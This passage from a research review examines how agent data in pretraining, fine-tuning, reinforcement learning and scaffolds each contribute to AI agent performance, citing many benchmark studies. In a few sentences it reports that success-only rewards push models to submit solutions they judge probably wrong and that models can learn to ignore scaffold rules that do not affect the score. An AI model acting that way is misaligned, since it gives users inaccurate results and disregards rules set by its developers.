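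Stage 3 introduced both agent trajectories and longer context, so the experiment can't show which caused the jump. The stage 2 model had trained on passages of only 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to extend its context window artificially to fit an agent's record. Some of the improvement may have come from the stage 3 model being able to read the whole record.

Even so, the 10.2% of bugs that the model fixed with borrowed opening steps is a useful figure. It is one of the few measurements of a fairly modern base model whose developers say they had not yet trained it on any agent trajectories.

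### The effect of agent data before post-training

Other researchers have isolated the effect of early agent data by training one version of a model with it and one without, then giving both the same post-training.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) presents a model with about 2 billion parameters. Tencent created 200 billion tokens of trajectories for it, which made up about 60% of the final stage of pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model from the Russian company Yandex, with a final training stage devoted to reasoning and tool use. In *MidTool* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues mid-trained small Qwen3 base models on 20.3 billion tokens of tool-related documents, code and synthetic examples.

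| Model | Test after identical post-training | Without the extra data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM 2B | SWE-bench Verified | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| AliceAI 80B | SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | BFCL, a test of calling tools correctly | 39.7% | 50.3% |

In the Youtu experiment, pass@8 also rose from 26.2% to 33.4%, so the trajectories seem to have made some new tasks solvable within eight attempts. However, the version with trajectories scored slightly lower on BFCL, the tool-calling test, at 58.0% compared with 59.3%.

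The 23-point gain for Yandex's model is harder to interpret, because the extra stage contained reasoning traces as well as agent data. After both models had the same fine-tuning, a version that had the reasoning stage but no tool-use data did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agent tests. Adding tool-use data closed much of the gap. But tested separately, the developers' software-engineering data added only 3 points on a software-engineering evaluation. Reasoning and agent data may work best together, or the separate experiments may have been too small to show the full effect.

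Jiang and colleagues tested different combinations of the data in their mid-training mixture. Adding trajectories built from real tools to the ordinary documents and code raised the BFCL score by 7.9 points over no mid-training, but the same data cut pass@1 on a test of simulated customer service from 8.5% to 4.2%. Only the complete mixture, which also included exercises based on the documents, improved every measure they reported. None of these small models, even those that had become better at calling tools, succeeded at web-search tasks that required gathering evidence over many steps.

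All three comparisons measure the models after post-training. They show that models trained on agent data early benefit more from later training, and ASAP suggests that they may also act better without it. Only the second effect matters for a base model that cannot be trained further.

### Agent data is becoming hard to avoid

*APTBench* described a growing trend in 2025 towards adding agent data before post-training, and the quantities have since become large. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), developers created more than a million task instances, ran an agent on each one and kept the valid, complete trajectories for mid-training. *SWE-Universe* (2026) did something similar for a Qwen3-Next model, using trajectories from five scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, the two that ASAP adapts for software repair. A base model mid-trained this way would have seen many examples of the kind of work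 that ASAP has it continue.

Differences in such data could also explain why general ability poorly predicts agent performance. *APTBench* compared six models whose base versions scored nearly the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

A developer who collects text from the internet for pretraining may pick up agent data without meaning to. One possible source is "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts that tell an AI agent how to do a particular job. Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, counted 170,226 skills on npm, a public registry of software packages, in February 2026 and 1,640,440 in June.

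Skills are effective training data. Sun and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had been through only one stage of general pretraining and mid-trained copies of it on different data, using the same number of tokens each time. They then gave these copies, and one with no mid-training, the same fine-tuning in tool calls. Averaged over four tests of tool use, the copy with no mid-training scored 28.5%. The others scored 33.3% after mid-training on general text, 44.1% after agent trajectories and 53.5% after skills. The skills came to about 348 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. These tests mostly check whether a model picks the right tool and calls it properly, so they don't show that the model could finish a long task.

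A developer who wanted a base model to remain a poor agent would therefore have to filter its pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for hazardous biology. Deciding what to remove would be harder than it was for biology, because a useful model needs to be trained on ordinary technical documents and code. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, such material raised the tool-calling score by 2.6 points even without synthetic trajectories.

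## What training for agency adds

When pretraining includes agent data, a model learns to predict records of agents at work. Post-training for agency goes further, because the model attempts whole tasks and developers adjust its weights according to the results. Someone who downloaded an untrainable model could not do this. How much they would lose depends on how much this training improves a model and how much of that improvement a scaffold could provide instead.

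### How developers train an agent

The training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect trajectories that ended in success and train the model to reproduce the thoughts and actions in them. For each trajectory, training lowers

−Σ_t log p_θ(r_t, a_t | q, h_{t−1}),

which falls as the model gives a higher probability to each thought r_t and action a_t, given the task q and the record so far. Observations stay in the input, but developers leave them out of the sum so that the model learns to act rather than to predict what a command will print.

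The trajectories can come from a stronger model or from the model itself. Song, Huang and colleagues (*SWE-Master*, 2026) had two strong open models attempt thousands of software repairs and kept about 12,600 successful trajectories. They chose tasks that these models solved only some of the time. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempt 7,249 repairs ten times each, then trained it on its own 6,548 successes, skipping any step with a badly formatted command.

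The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Golubev and colleagues repeated these steps more than 100 times:

1. Run the current model ten times on each task in a batch.
2. Test the code it leaves behind. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, minus a penalty if it took too many steps.
3. Compare the scores for each task, as GRPO does, and adjust the weights to make everything the model wrote in above-average attempts more likely and everything it wrote in below-average attempts less likely.

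Suppose two of the ten attempts at a task succeed and none takes too many steps. The average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each failure gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The same advantage applies to every step of an attempt, so training also encourages the useless steps in a success and discourages the good ones in a failure. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but they slow training down.

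The model's own attempts include its typical mistakes, which are missing from a stronger model's successes. Some projects discard attempts that overflow the context window, but Golubev and colleagues found that many of these attempts were repetitive loops. If developers discard them, training never penalises looping, and the model may loop more often.

Training on the final score can also teach a model when to stop. Early in *SWE-Master*'s reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, steps or tokens before the model submitted anything, although 24.3% of these had already fixed the bug. Song and colleagues began testing the code as it stood when these attempts ended and giving half credit if it worked. Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only success encourages a model to submit a solution even when it is probably wrong.

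### Why small gains per step matter

If an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and each step has an independent probability p of success, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

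In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) uses the success rate over 20 steps at 95% reliability per step to explain why early autonomous agents such as AutoGPT disappointed people. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step would be easy to overlook in a test of single steps, but it means a tenth as many errors, so the agent can handle jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

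The calculation leaves out recovery from errors. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent notices and repairs half of these mistakes. Only 0.5% of steps then do lasting damage, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, success reaches 90%. So it matters that Qwen's post-trained model made another valid edit after a failed test twice as often as its base model did. Recovery also depends on the job, since an agent can rewrite bad code but may be unable to reverse a payment.

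Errors are not independent either. Some tasks are harder than others, and one failed edit often leads to more. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half averages 99%, but it would complete 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% for an agent that gets 99% of steps right on every task.

### Gains with the scaffold held fixed

Golubev and colleagues tested each version of their model in the same scaffold, which closely followed SWE-agent. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of SWE-rebench repairs that they kept out of the training data.

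| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified: pass@1 | Pass@10 | SWE-rebench (June): pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.6% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 43.9% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 31.2% | 53.7% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 31.7% | 53.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved more tasks in an average single attempt than the original solved in ten attempts per task. Picking the best of ten attempts from the original model would therefore not have matched the trained model, even with a perfect way of recognising correct repairs. The improvement per step may have been modest. On a 40-step task with no recovery from errors, raising the success rate per step from 94.7% to 97.7% would raise the success rate for the whole task from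 11.4% to 39.0%.

The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands. A scaffold with a more suitable format might have fixed some of them, as ASAP's log format did for base models. But formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because reinforcement learning nearly doubled pass@1 after the fine-tuning meant to correct the formatting. The second stage's smaller gain may be partly due to its context window, which was twice as long.

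In *SWE-Master*, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 57.8% after fine-tuning on the stronger models' trajectories, and 61.4% after reinforcement learning. The first score was measured with OpenHands and the other two with a lighter scaffold based on it, so the change of scaffold may explain a little of the first gain. These results probably differ from those of Golubev and colleagues because a model can learn more from imitating a much better agent than from imitating its own occasional successes.

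Some projects gain less. Golubev and colleagues list two others that used reinforcement learning without a stronger teacher. DeepSWE raised Qwen3-32B from 23.0% to 42.2%, but SkyRL-Agent raised Qwen3-14B only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

Training can also add a good deal to a model that already works well as an agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor did the reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that its customers use.

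| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5 as reported by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 50.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 73.0% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears when measured against the score that Kimi's developer reported. Cursor's training may have raised the score there partly by fitting the model better to Cursor's scaffold. The largest gain is on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, and Cursor designed the training to resemble such work. Cursor also trained the model on a large body of code before the reinforcement learning, so not all of the improvement came from practice as an agent.

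### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more dependably. Yang Yue and colleagues made an influential case for the second view in 2025. According to Qu's summary of their findings in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning did far better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had enough attempts. This would mean that the training mostly elicits existing abilities, as optimised scaffolds also seem to do on many tasks. Someone with a locked model could then get much of the benefit by retrying, on tasks where software can recognise a correct answer.

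In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this on small models whose entire training they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations each one needed. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a chosen range of difficulty.

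On problems with 2 to 10 operations, this practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, in line with Yang Yue and colleagues' view. On harder problems, practice with 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128, by up to 42 points. It even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability under two conditions:

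- Pretraining has left room for improvement on the task.
- The practice problems are at the edge of the model's competence, so that it fails most of the time but occasionally succeeds.

They also varied the story in which the problems were set. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skills to a given kind of story when problems of that kind made up just 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent.

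Later work suggests that the order of training matters too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On school mathematics, applying it directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning had narrowed the range of solutions the model produced. However, they measured success over at most 32 attempts, so the model without reinforcement learning might have caught up with more.

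Qu proposes reconciling these results by looking at what a model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it can do each part but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it can't do some of the parts, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could reliably do every part but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the parts solved this.

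Experiments on agents generally use fewer attempts per task, so they provide less evidence about the limits of ability. Cursor reports that the average score and the best of several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning, and training raised the pass@10 of Golubev and colleagues' Qwen model by 27.4 points. At least that share of tasks became solvable within ten attempts, but the original weights might have solved some of them in 128 attempts. The same experiment also shows that two models can differ mainly in dependability. In the same scaffold, gpt-oss-120b matched the trained Qwen model's pass@10 of 58.4%, but its pass@1 was 22.8%, while the Qwen model's was 39.0%.

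The distinction between existing and new ability matters less in practice for long tasks. Qu points out that a solution found once in 100,000 attempts and one found once in five both count as existing ability. A scaffold can find the more common solution by retrying, but few people could run enough attempts to find the rare one. Training that made the rare solution common would be as valuable to them as a new ability.

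### Training can tie a model to its scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold may not behave the same way in another. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on questions where sending several searches at once tended to give better answers. They varied only the system prompt and scored only the final answer and its format. After training with a single prompt, the model searched in parallel on 91% of turns with that prompt. It did so on 45% of turns with other prompts that asked for parallel search or set out the task in a common agent format, and on 2% with prompts that did neither.

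Training on all 33 prompts at once did not help, because the model practised too little with each one. Training on three at a time worked better, with software replacing each prompt once the model reliably searched in parallel with it. On 12 new prompts, none of which contained an instruction to search in parallel, this model did so on 89% of turns and answered 51.3% of questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for the model trained with one prompt and 35.8% for the untrained model.

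Other developers vary the whole scaffold. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in many small scaffolds with interchangeable parts, so that the model's strategies don't depend on any one scaffold. Commercial scaffolds were poor training environments because they contain many rules that don't affect the score, so the model could learn to ignore them.

Training across several scaffolds does not guarantee success. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning across four scaffolds raised Qwen3-8B's average on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.5 to 0.8 points over supervised fine-tuning, and made no significant difference in a fifth scaffold. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, as the best and worst differed by 7.1 points. But this was a weak test of reinforcement learning, because the model learned from a fixed set of recorded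 attempts at 183 tasks instead of making new ones as it improved. *HarnessBandit* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on fresh attempts. In an unfamiliar scaffold, training raised pass@3 and the average score, but the share of tasks solved on all three attempts stayed at 26.7%.

Some skills learned outside an agent loop carry over to work inside one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on non-agentic software repair also made the model better at agentic repair.

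In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues used the household game ALFWorld to test models with and without post-training, varying the task types, the tool descriptions and how much help the scaffold gave. A more helpful scaffold made a large difference to untrained models. But adding it only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it in place, and their smaller model didn't benefit from training at all without a scaffold's help.

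These results suggest that scaffolding and training are not fully interchangeable. Users of a frozen model can still get the large gain that a helpful scaffold gives a model without agent training, but not the further gain from training the model inside that scaffold. If the developer trained the model as an agent before freezing it, users may have to imitate the scaffold used in training to get the full benefit, because they cannot retrain the model to suit their own.

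### Moving a scaffold's benefits into the weights

Training can also replace part of a scaffold. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B in three steps:

1. An AI agent develops a specialised scaffold for each kind of task, with its own tools, written advice and automatic checks.
2. The Qwen model attempts practice tasks in a minimal scaffold that has only a shell. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews each action before it runs, using a guide based on the specialised scaffold, and makes the smallest correction that the guide calls for.
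3. The researchers fine-tune the Qwen model on the corrected trajectories, then remove the reviewer and the specialised scaffold.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld, all variants | Planning chemical syntheses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained, minimal scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

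The corrections had to build on the model's own attempts. On the chemistry tasks, the Qwen model reached 30% with the full method but only 12% when fine-tuned on GPT-5.6 Sol's own trajectories. Ye and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's trajectories rarely include the mistakes a weaker one makes, so the weaker model never learns how to recover from them. Having GPT-5.6 Sol review the Qwen model's actions without the guide gave 11%, and giving the reviewer the correct answers gave 15%.

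The table is fairly encouraging for someone with a locked model. With its specialised scaffold, the untrained model came within three points of the trained model on average. That gap could be chance, since each test had between 56 and 100 items and the researchers ran it once. The untrained model did better on chemistry, where its scaffold supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for checking molecules. The main loss would be efficiency. On spreadsheets, the untrained model with its specialised scaffold read about 516,000 tokens per task, compared with 222,000 for the trained model.

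Another option is to leave the reviewer in place. When two leading models reviewed their own actions with the guide, they averaged 81.1% across the three kinds of task, compared with 78.1% using the specialised scaffold directly and 68.6% using only the minimal one. This works with frozen weights, but every step needs an extra model call, and Ye and colleagues found that weaker reviewers could do harm.

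Cursor moved a different part of the scaffold, compaction, into the weights. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 wrote its own summaries of the record, and training encouraged or discouraged them based on the final score on the task. Cursor found that these summaries consistently led to fewer errors than prompted ones and used far fewer tokens. A locked model can still write summaries, but it cannot learn from experience which details it will need later.

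### Improving the model and scaffold together

*VACE* (Qi, He et al., 2026) compares all four combinations of fixed and improving weights and scaffolds. Its joint method alternates between reinforcement learning and changes to the scaffold's written skills and instructions. It keeps a scaffold change only if the change raises the updated model's score on separate validation tasks. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that gives partial credit.

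| What improved | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Scaffold only | 35.3% | 61.6% |
| Weights only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Both | 45.3% | 75.2% |

A lock would limit users to the first two rows, leaving them 10.0 and 13.6 points below the joint method. These figures are approximate, because there were only 109 and 71 test tasks and one trained agent for each condition. The scaffold search also did not redesign the tools, so a broader search might have closed some of the gap.

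The two kinds of improvement can also interfere with each other. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 44 proposed scaffold changes made the updated model worse on the validation tasks. *CoTrace* (2026) found a similar problem with training data. When its software trained a model on 149 to 308 successes per round, drawn from all the scaffolds it had tried, no weight update improved the agent enough to be kept. Training on just 30 to 50 successes per round from the scaffold in use let the agent solve six more of the 102 tasks.

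*CoTrace* also recorded whether each gain came from the scaffold or the weights. With joint reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B solved 12 more tasks (from 78 to 90), five because of scaffold changes and seven because of training. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B also solved 12 more (from 67 to 79), all because of training. Searching for a better scaffold without training added four tasks for the larger model and one for the smaller. The totals are probably a little high because *CoTrace* used the same 102 tasks to choose which updates to keep and to measure the results. Repeated runs differed by about two tasks, so the difference between the two methods for the smaller model is too large to be noise.

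### Which gains a lock would withhold

A scaffold can provide some of these gains without changing the model. It can use a command format that suits the model, submit whatever code exists when time runs out, and enforce routines such as checking a spreadsheet after editing it. These measures replace much of what a poorly adapted model learns first in training, including some of the improvement from Golubev and colleagues' initial fine-tuning and most of what *Harness-Zero* moved into the weights.

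Training that makes every decision slightly better is harder to replace. A scaffold can have the model propose several actions at each step and choose among them, but this multiplies the computation over 100 steps and helps only if the model can tell which action is best. Training the model to recover from errors is also harder to replace, because code can report that a test failed, but the model has to find another repair. A user of a frozen model would therefore lose most on long, varied jobs where nobody can write the routine down in advance and the model's judgement has to be right many times in a row.

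## Measuring the shares of model and scaffold

The user of a frozen model can improve the scaffold but not the weights, so it would help to know how much each contributes to an agent's success. Leaderboards usually give one score for the two together, so the winner may have a better model, a better scaffold, or a model and scaffold that suit each other unusually well. Researchers have tried to separate these effects, but some conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the model, while others conclude that it barely matters.

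### Scaffolding measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared prompts, tools, scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning by converting their benefits into a common unit. They asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

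1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing C.
2. Add the technique and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that reaches p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model in a new scaffold does as well as a plain model trained with five times the computing, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, so many of their estimates are minimums. They put the gain from LATS, an agent scaffold that searches through alternative solutions, at more than 10 on a set of short programming problems. LATS also made the model cost about 80 times as much to run. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests and smaller gains on others.

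The comparison also included InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model post-trained to follow instructions. Its gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, but it had no gain on many other language tests. The 3,900 figure is hundreds of times the scaffold's, but the two come from different tests, so their ratio doesn't measure the relative value of post-training and scaffolding. More training compute also tends to improve many abilities at once, whereas most of these techniques help with only some tasks.

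### How to separate the two effects

Later studies run several models in several scaffolds and compare the results. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in scaffold X and 70% in scaffold Y, while model B solves 30% and 40%. Switching from B to A adds 30 points in either scaffold, and switching from X to Y adds 10 points with either model. But if B solved only 20% in Y, switching to Y would raise A's score and lower B's, which statisticians call an interaction.

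Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied this idea to public leaderboards. If P is the probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ_m + γ_s + δ_ms − b_j,

where μ_m is the model's ability, γ_s the scaffold's contribution, δ_ms an adjustment for that particular pair, and b_j the task's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, a scale on which going from 94% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The model's share is the variance of μ divided by the combined variance of μ, γ and δ, and the other shares work the same way.

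Bulut analyzed 143 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and attributed 88% of the variance in ability to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two. Because variance is based on squared differences, these shares make the scaffold's effect look smaller relative to the model's than it is. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would, by Bulut's estimates, raise the chance of success to 82%, and a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to 62%.

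SWE-bench Verified is harder to analyse because 93 of its 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, the analysis can't separate their effects. Across 166 submissions, the model's share was 53%, the scaffold's 38% and their particular pairing's 9%. To separate the effects better, Bulut repeated the analysis on 35 submissions in which the same models and scaffolds appeared in different combinations. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, although the plausible range for the scaffold's share was still 2% to 39%.

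These shares describe only the differences between agents, and much of the variation in results has other causes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of all variance to the difficulty of individual tasks, 26% to differences between benchmarks and 24% to unexplained variation, which leaves about 17% for models, scaffolds and all their interactions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also separates the variation between repeated runs of the same agent, which can otherwise be mistaken for an interaction.

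### Evidence for large scaffold effects

*How good is your harness?*, an analysis presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also studied Terminal-Bench 2.0 but found that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. In Bulut's results, by contrast, a typical difference between models was more than three times as large as one between scaffolds, even after allowing for the squaring. The two analyses may have covered different submissions. Comparing only the best choices also depends heavily on a few extreme cases, while variance describes the whole range. Both analyses found that some scaffolds work better with certain models.

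Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the predictions more than adding the model. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

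Gundlach and colleagues' result is about value for money. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price first removes part of their advantage. The comparison also depends on the quality of the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. They point out that the other scaffolds would have looked far better next to one that couldn't use tools.

One of the largest gaps between scaffolds comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high with Claude Code as with the standard scaffold, CORE-Agent.

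| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, scored 51% with CORE-Agent and almost ten points less with Claude Code. A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would have ranked it above Opus 4.5.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a planned comparison of three scaffolds and five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but they did not consistently do so. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by as much as 28 points between scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools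 from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

### Evidence for small scaffold effects

In February 2026, METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, checked whether Claude Code and Codex do much better than a basic loop. Both are elaborate products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, which could give them a large advantage. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

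METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

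The tasks may have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. People mostly use these scaffolds interactively, while METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in that scaffold. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these scaffolds gave either model a large advantage on long unsupervised tasks.

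In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

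The success rates differed by at most eight points for either model, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. The token counts differed by a factor of about 40, but the real difference is probably smaller. Goose's count for Qwen works out to roughly 700 tokens per step, which seems too few to include the instructions and record that a scaffold normally resends each time, so Goose may have counted only some of the text it sent. Vats and Golev list differences in counting as a possible cause of the gap.

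Interpreting a gap of a few points requires knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs exactly. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was only 0.2 points across four models.

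Some pairs of model and scaffold showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks than the other scaffolds. When a response reached its length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 34 of OpenCode's runs ended this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Differences in cost also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in others.

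A basic scaffold may be good enough for many current models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a simple ReAct scaffold matched or beat the scores developers had reported for their models in 61 of 66 cases, within the margin of error.

### Why the results conflict

The scaffold's measured effect depends heavily on how poor the weakest scaffold in the study is. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Including such a badly connected scaffold in a study will produce a very large effect, while comparing three mature products probably won't. Whether a scaffold is poor also depends on the model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a scaffold designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, whose complex tool formats are harder for small models to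 follow. Similarly, the redesigned scaffolds that helped Gemma 4 so much on business tasks replaced one that suited it badly.

The measured shares also depend on the range of models tested. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. They ran 18 models in each of their five scaffolds and measured the gap between the best and worst results.

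| Models included | Typical gap between models in the same scaffold | Typical gap between scaffolds with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 47.9 points | 8.3 points |
| The five with the highest scores | 7.9 points | 9.6 points |

Among the top five models, the gap between scaffolds was nearly the same as among all 18, but the gap between models was so much smaller that the scaffold mattered at least as much as the model. Some of that narrowing is expected, because the gap between the best and worst model is usually smaller when fewer models are compared. Koc and colleagues also caution that they chose the top five using the same scores. Even so, someone choosing among the best models can reasonably care more about the scaffold than someone who might use any of the 18.

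Studies also measure different outcomes. A scaffold can make an agent much cheaper without making it more successful, as in Gundlach and colleagues' strongest cases. Time limits can turn a difference in speed into a difference in accuracy. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold, cut accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could still solve the tasks, but not within the original limit.

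Finally, developers may have trained a model to work in one of the scaffolds. This may explain Opus 4.5's success with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, though CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have held back a more capable model. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train other models, found that developers' own scaffolds consistently beat OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 18.3% in Gemini CLI and 14.9% in OpenCode. But METR found no such advantage, and Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better on *ShellBench* in Hermes than in Claude Code.

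### Why none of these figures gives the share due to post-training

Bulut's 88% describes how much the models on the leaderboard differ from one another. Almost all of them had already been post-trained, so the comparison leaves out whatever post-training gave to every model. The figure is therefore not the share of an agent's ability that comes from training, or the share that would be unavailable if the weights were locked.

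To see why, divide a model's ability into two parts:

μ_m = a_m + t_m,

where a_m is what it had after pretraining and t_m is what post-training added. If post-training adds the same amount to every model, t_m has no variance and contributes nothing to the model's share. This would be true even if none of the models could finish a single task without it. If post-training adds different amounts, those differences count towards the model's share, but so do differences in size and pretraining data, and the calculation can't tell them apart.

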